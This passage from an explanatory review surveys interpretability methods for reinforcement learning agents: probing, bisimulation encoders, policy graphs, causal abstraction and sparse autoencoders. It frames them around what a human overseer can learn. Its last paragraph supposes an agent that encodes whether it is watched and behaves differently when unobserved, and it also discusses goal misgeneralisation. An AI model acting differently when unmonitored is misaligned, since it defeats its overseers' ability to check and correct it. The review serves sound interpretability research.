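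Mini and colleagues (2023) tried the second approach on an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right part of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right corner. Eleven channels in its network tracked the cheese's position, and the researchers could partly control where the agent went by changing them. So the agent used the cheese's position, but this competed with a habit of going to the corner.

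### Predictions about other cars

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to a much messier environment based on recorded traffic. It compared a network that imitates recorded drivers, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, a network that predicts the paths of several vehicles. The probes had to predict which 12.5-metre-wide grid cell another car would occupy one to four seconds later.

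Probes on the networks' activations outperformed probes on the raw input, but mostly for simple behaviour such as driving straight. With more training data, the networks encoded relatively more information about cars that would soon be close. They did not clearly distinguish nearby cars that were approaching from those moving away.

The imitating network and the reinforcement learning agent left the road more often when all the other cars were removed, even though this should make driving easier. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the networks partly rely on other cars spuriously, probably because nearly all the training scenes contain several vehicles. The effect shrank with more training data.

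Jeon and colleagues also examined what the networks encoded before collisions. The probes' signal for the region near the agent's car became strong only in the last second, which they consider too late to avoid a crash. This result may exaggerate the weakness, because the analysis covers only episodes that ended in a collision and so leaves out any in which a network recognised a danger early and braked in time.

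Jeon and colleagues intervened by changing the predicted position of another car in an early layer, and used a second probe in a later layer to read the agent's own planned path. In some cases they made the other car appear to cross the agent's path, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction.

| Network | Cases | Cases in which the decoded plan changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of recorded drivers | 59 | 36 |
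| Reinforcement learning | 58 | 37 |
| SMART | 64 | 40 |

This is good evidence that information about other cars feeds into the network's plan, although the main results don't report how often random vectors have the same effect. The evidence that better predictions lead to safer plans is weaker, because only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting a mistake, and five of those came from the reinforcement learning agent. The outcome was also measured with another probe rather than by how the car moved. The Sokoban studies show that a probe can predict an agent's actions well and still have little influence on them, so the next step would be to let the altered networks drive in the simulator and count the collisions.

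## Does a behaviour-preserving representation make an agent easier to interpret?

Researchers needed several studies to work out how a single Sokoban network stores its plans. Interpreting an agent might be easier if its encoder discarded everything that doesn't affect rewards or later states. An overseer, the person who decides whether to trust the agent, would then have fewer states to inspect. In the paddle game, bisimulation reduces 65,536 states to 50 groups. If the encoder also preserves behavioural distances, an overseer puzzled by a decision can look up the recorded frames with the nearest codes and see which situations the agent should treat alike.

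*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly argues for summarising a policy by clusters of states. People then only need to understand the summary and the similarity measure used to build it. If that measure is a bisimulation metric, it is still hard to understand.

### Abstract policy graphs

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) presents an algorithm that draws such summaries automatically, as abstract policy graphs. Each node is a group of states the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another under the agent's policy. The algorithm needs the policy, its value function, recorded transitions and a list of on/off features for each state.

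1. It groups the recorded states by the action the agent takes in them.
2. Within each group, it scores every feature. The score is the difference in average value between states with and without the feature, multiplied by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of states that have it.
3. It splits a group along the feature with the highest score, and repeats this until every score is below a threshold.
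4. It counts how often the agent moves from each group to each other group.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated production task, in which the agent makes an item out of other items and the state records which items it has. As the number of states rose from 32 to about a billion, the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. With 15 items, the algorithm needed only 10% of the states to identify, with over 93% accuracy, which features mattered in a given state. The graphs predicted future actions correctly in a deterministic environment, but in a random one their accuracy declined steadily with the number of steps ahead.

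The score in step 2 can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose the agent always presses a button that earns 1 if two switches are in the same position and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the average value is 0.5 for each position of either switch. Both features therefore score zero, and the algorithm leaves all four states in one group.

Bisimulation would separate them. It would also make the arrows more accurate in a random environment, where states in one of Topin and Veloso's groups can have different chances of reaching the next group and the graph shows only the average. But the graph would be larger, with 50 groups for the paddle game instead of the 10 you get by grouping states with the same best action and value.

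These graphs are readable largely because every split uses a named feature, such as whether the agent has item 3, and a learned code has no named features. The tested policies also came from a planning method that uses no neural network. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016) did start from embedded states, but Topin and Veloso point out that a person had to group them and work out what the members of each group had in common. CAPS, a later method covered in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes each abstract state in a sentence of ordinary language.

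There is little direct evidence that behaviour-preserving representations help people understand agents. Topin and Veloso mention a user study in progress but give no results. The papers on DeepMDP, DBC and MICo and the comparison by Luo and colleagues did not test whether people understood the agents better. The nearest substitutes are the denoising factor and two-dimensional plots of the codes, which indicate whether an encoder places similar states together. A direct test would show people a frame's nearest neighbours according to either a bisimulation-trained encoder or an ordinary one, and compare how well people predict the agent's next action with each.

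### What identical codes guarantee

If two frames have the same code and the policy reads only the code, the agent chooses each action with the same probability in both. An overseer can rely on this without knowing anything else about the network. For example, if the code never changes with the background, no background can trigger a hidden behaviour.

The guarantee fails if the policy has another input, such as a memory of earlier frames. It also requires identical codes, and a network rarely gives two different images the same code. Suppose the code is a single number $z$, and the agent goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-100(z-0.5)})$. The codes 0.48 and 0.52 are close together, but the agent goes right 12% of the time at the first and 88% at the second. Nearest neighbours are therefore a good guide to the agent's actions only if its policy changes gradually with the code.

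An agent may, however, treat two states the same way even when their codes differ. A probe may decode a variable that the policy ignores, as the Sokoban interventions showed. A behaviour-preserving encoder can still keep such variables, because bisimulation preserves whatever affects the consequences of any action, whether or not the present policy uses it. In the paddle game, for example, the 50 codes always determine the number of moves left, but an agent that simply moves towards the fruit never uses that number.

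### Why a single coordinate may mean nothing

Suppose an encoder for the paddle game outputs two numbers, the paddle's column $p$ and the fruit's column $f$. If we rotate each pair by 45 degrees, the new numbers are $(p-f)/\sqrt2$ and $(p+f)/\sqrt2$.

| Frame | Original code | Rotated code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paddle in column 1, fruit in column 3 | (1, 3) | (−1.41, 2.83) |
| Paddle in column 4, fruit in column 3 | (4, 3) | (0.71, 4.95) |
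| Distance between the codes | 3 | 3 |

Only the paddle has moved, but both entries of the rotated code have changed. The next layer's weights can undo the rotation, so the agent can act exactly as before. Rotation preserves straight-line distances, so a loss that depends only on those distances has the same value for both encoders. Here the rotation happens to produce a useful coordinate, since the sign of the first entry gives the direction to move. A rotation by 30 degrees would instead produce $0.87p-0.5f$ and $0.5p+0.87f$, which have no obvious meaning.

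A rotation changes the distance that DBC uses, from 3 to 4.24 in the example. DBC's loss can therefore favour some axes over others, but nothing in it favours axes that match concepts people have names for.

Other parts of a network can give its coordinates a special role. The encoder of the Sokoban network has two layers with no nonlinearity between them. Taufeeque and colleagues note that these layers have "no privileged basis", so they multiplied the two layers' weights together before interpreting them. The recurrent layers, by contrast, apply nonlinear functions to each number separately, and many individual channels turned out to have a clear meaning.

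Requiring codes to be sparse and non-negative has a similar effect. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the sparse codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so neither is still sparse and one has a negative entry. *LpWM* (2026) trains a world model with this requirement. In the resulting codes, the positions of the non-zero entries indicate the kind of motion under way, and their sizes give the state within that motion. The requirement also helped with planning on a task called PushT, where the sparse model's success rate was up to 57% higher than a dense model's with predictors of intermediate size.

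### Goals that coincided in training

Behavioural similarity depends on the reward, and the training data may not show which of two goals is being rewarded. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end. Suppose one encoder records the distance to the coin and another records the distance to the end of the level. Their outputs match on every training frame, so any loss computed from those frames and outputs, including a bisimulation loss, is the same for both. If the coin is moved halfway along the level, the second encoder no longer tells the agent where the coin is.

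The problem comes from the training levels, not from the definition of bisimulation. A bisimulation metric computed on levels with coins in many places would separate a state next to the coin from a state next to the end. The encoder never had to separate them because the training levels contained no such states.

Even if the encoder records both distances, the policy may still pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually detect it by identifying a network's goal directly. Researchers can't infer that goal from distances between codes, because those distances reflect the reward the designers specified, not what the policy does with the code.

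### Causal abstraction

Researchers can find out which algorithm a network follows by changing the network's activations and comparing the result with what the algorithm would do. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) develop a general theory of such tests in *Causal Abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

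The usual test is an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) traces to earlier work by Geiger and colleagues. Suppose we think a network that controls a paddle computes $D=f-p$, stores it in one hidden unit, and moves the paddle according to the sign of $D$.

1. Run the network with the paddle in column 2 and the fruit in column 4. Here $D=2$, so the algorithm moves right.
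2. Run it with the paddle in column 3 and the fruit in column 1. Here $D=-2$, so the algorithm moves left.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the unit's activation with its value from the second.

The algorithm predicts that the network will now move left, although the fruit on the screen is to the right. If the network still moves right, the hypothesis is wrong, even if a probe can read $D$ perfectly from that unit. If the prediction holds for every pair of frames, the unit plays the role of $D$.

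We can write the condition as an equation. Let $\tau$ translate the network's inputs and activations into the algorithm's variables, and let $\omega$ translate each intervention $i$ on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Then

$$\tau\bigl(\mathrm{Network}_i(x)\bigr) = \mathrm{Algorithm}_{\omega(i)}\bigl(\tau(x)\bigr).$$

An MDP homomorphism satisfies an equation of the same form. In a deterministic environment where action $a$ takes state $s$ to $T(s,a)$,

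$$f\bigl(T(s,a)\bigr) = T'\bigl(f(s),g_s(a)\bigr),$$

where $f$ now maps states to the smaller problem, as in the earlier definition. In both cases, making a change and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then making the matching change. Mathematicians say that the two operations "commute".

| | MDP homomorphism | Causal abstraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System to simplify | Environment | Network |
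| Simpler version | Smaller decision problem | Algorithm |
| Change | The agent's action | A researcher's edit to the activations |
| What must match | Rewards and next states | The results of the computation |

An agent can satisfy either condition without the other. An encoder might output a perfect bisimulation code, which a tangled policy network then turns into actions. The agent's environment then has a simple description, but the agent's computation may not. Conversely, a CoinRun agent might implement "run right and jump over obstacles" exactly, with an encoder that doesn't preserve the information needed to reach the coin. An overseer would learn more about this agent from the causal abstraction, because it describes what the agent does.

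A causal abstraction can also be too coarse to be useful. Every deterministic network implements the "algorithm" that maps each input directly to the network's own output, with no variables in between. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that for large networks, the practical aim is an approximate match. The Sokoban network illustrates both points. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels for the next action, the agent made the intended move about 99% of the time, compared with 53% for the channels that hold its longer route. The next-action channels are only a short step from the output, so they match almost perfectly but explain the least.

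### Sparse autoencoders on agents

Researchers can use causal abstraction to test a proposed variable, but they first have to find one. A single activation often mixes several quantities. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) attributes this to policies representing far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so that one quantity, such as the action of a robot's gripper, is spread over several coordinates.

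A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. It encodes an activation vector $x$ as a longer list of numbers $f_1,\dots,f_m$, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the vector as $\hat x$. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |f_j|,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. The loss contains no reward or next state, so the method looks for quantities that recur in the activations, whether or not they matter for decisions.

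In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to an agent trained partly by reinforcement learning. The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets by shape, under one of two hidden rules. For example, circles go in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. A good agent guesses a rule and switches if the environment rejects its first move. The autoencoder was also trained to predict the agent's preferences among actions from the sparse code, which encourages the code to keep features relevant to behaviour.

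The researchers looked for features at least 80% precise for a concept, meaning the concept was present in at least 80% of the cases where the feature was active. Recall is the share of the concept's cases in which at least one such feature was active.

| Concept | Recall | Precision of the combined features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of the chosen object | 79% | 72% |
| Chosen bucket | 100% | 51% |

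The last column is lower than 80% because the features' errors add up. Suppose four features are all active on the same eight correct cases, and each is also active on two wrong cases of its own. Each feature is 80% precise, but an overseer who treated any active feature as a sign of the concept would be right in eight cases and wrong in eight.

Some features had clear interpretations. One was active when the agent began an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that succeeded about half the time. But the chosen shape and bucket are parts of the agent's action, and the autoencoder's training rewarded it for predicting actions, so it is not very surprising that some features represent them. Tan and colleagues used the autoencoder only to analyse recorded activations, so their results don't show that the agent uses these features.

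Sparse autoencoders did not make a Sokoban agent easier to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues trained them on the 32 numbers, or channels, that each layer stores for a square. Every interpretable feature they found already existed in a single channel, and the features predicted the agent's next move less well than the channels did, with an F1 score about 0.06 lower on average. Sparse autoencoders have little to separate when a network's individual channels are already meaningful.

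*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports experiments that set single features to zero in networks controlling robots from camera images and written instructions, while the robot was acting. In one policy, OpenVLA, three features accounted for nearly all of the drop in success. In one part of another policy, π0.5, removing any of the top features caused a large drop. The researchers interpret this as broad sensitivity, not as evidence that each feature controls a specific event. OpenVLA learned from demonstrations, so its features may not be typical of agents that learn from reward.

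### Do sparse codes keep what decisions need?

An overseer might want to control or monitor a network through a few of its sparse features. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, tested whether these are enough for a controller that decides if a language model should ask for more information, refuse or assist. They compared the best possible controller that is given only the selected features with the best possible one that is given everything about the case.

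In one example, two requests fell under the same written policy and had the same code. The table shows the loss for each response, based on human ratings, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Assist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrange an accessible meeting and a referral | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0 |
| Fabricate supporting documents | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

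With full information, the controller assists with the first request and refuses the second, for an average loss of 0.05. If it can't tell them apart, the best it can do is refuse both, for a loss of 0.3125. Further training of the controller can't close this gap, because the missing information isn't in its input.

Over 96 cases, giving the controller two on/off features along with the written policy still left average gaps of 0.117 and 0.108 for two separately trained autoencoders. Two on/off features can form four codes, and three codes would be enough to identify the right response, so the problem is the choice of features rather than their number. Li and Shen ranked the features one at a time, which can select two that carry much the same information.

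Many of the gaps disappeared with more features, but this is weak evidence that the features are good. With 64 on/off features, an encoder could give each of the 96 cases its own code, which would make the gap zero whatever the features meant. The result also covers only selected features in on/off form. The full sparse code, which includes the strength of every feature, may keep much more information.

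Checking cases in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose asking and assisting are equally good in one case, asking and refusing in a second, and assisting and refusing in a third. Any two cases share a good response, but no response is good in all three, so an encoder can safely merge any pair but not all three. Li and Shen constructed this conflict by hand. They found one candidate in natural language, but it did not hold up in further tests.

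The same calculation would work for a reinforcement learning agent whose optimal action values are known. The loss would be the value the agent gives up by not choosing the best action.

### What an overseer may want to read

A code with enough information for an agent to choose its moves may not have enough for someone overseeing the agent. In the paddle game, an overseer who sees only the three-symbol code can predict the agent's move but not always whether the agent will catch the fruit. When the symbol is "fruit to the left", with one move left and all positions equally likely, the agent catches the fruit only half the time. The 50 bisimulation codes determine both the move and the outcome.

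But bisimulation drops anything that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose a warning light comes on when the paddle's motor overheats, and this has no effect on the game. A bisimulation encoder gives the same code whether the light is on or off, so an overseer who monitors only the code won't notice the overheating. The shared code does prove that the agent won't slow down to protect the motor, but the overseer has to compare frames with the light on and off to discover this, and would only do so if they already knew that the light matters.

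Self-prediction also makes an agent's predictions harder to view. An agent that learns by reconstructing images can output its predictions as pictures, which let researchers see DreamerV3's mistakes with backgrounds. For a self-predictive agent, researchers have to train a separate decoder to turn codes into images, and the decoder has to fill in whatever the encoder dropped.

General agents can discard less information. The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals involving the motor must encode how the motor overheats, and that an overseer could recover this from the agent's choices.

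Designers could let the policy read a small code while the overseer uses a second network that sees the whole image. The agent still can't react to anything its own code leaves out, and the overseer can see the warning light. But the second network shows the overseer what is in the scene, not what the agent has encoded. Designers could instead train the agent's encoder to keep the variables the overseer cares about, but the policy could then use them too. If one of those variables is whether the overseer is watching, the agent could learn to behave differently when unobserved.
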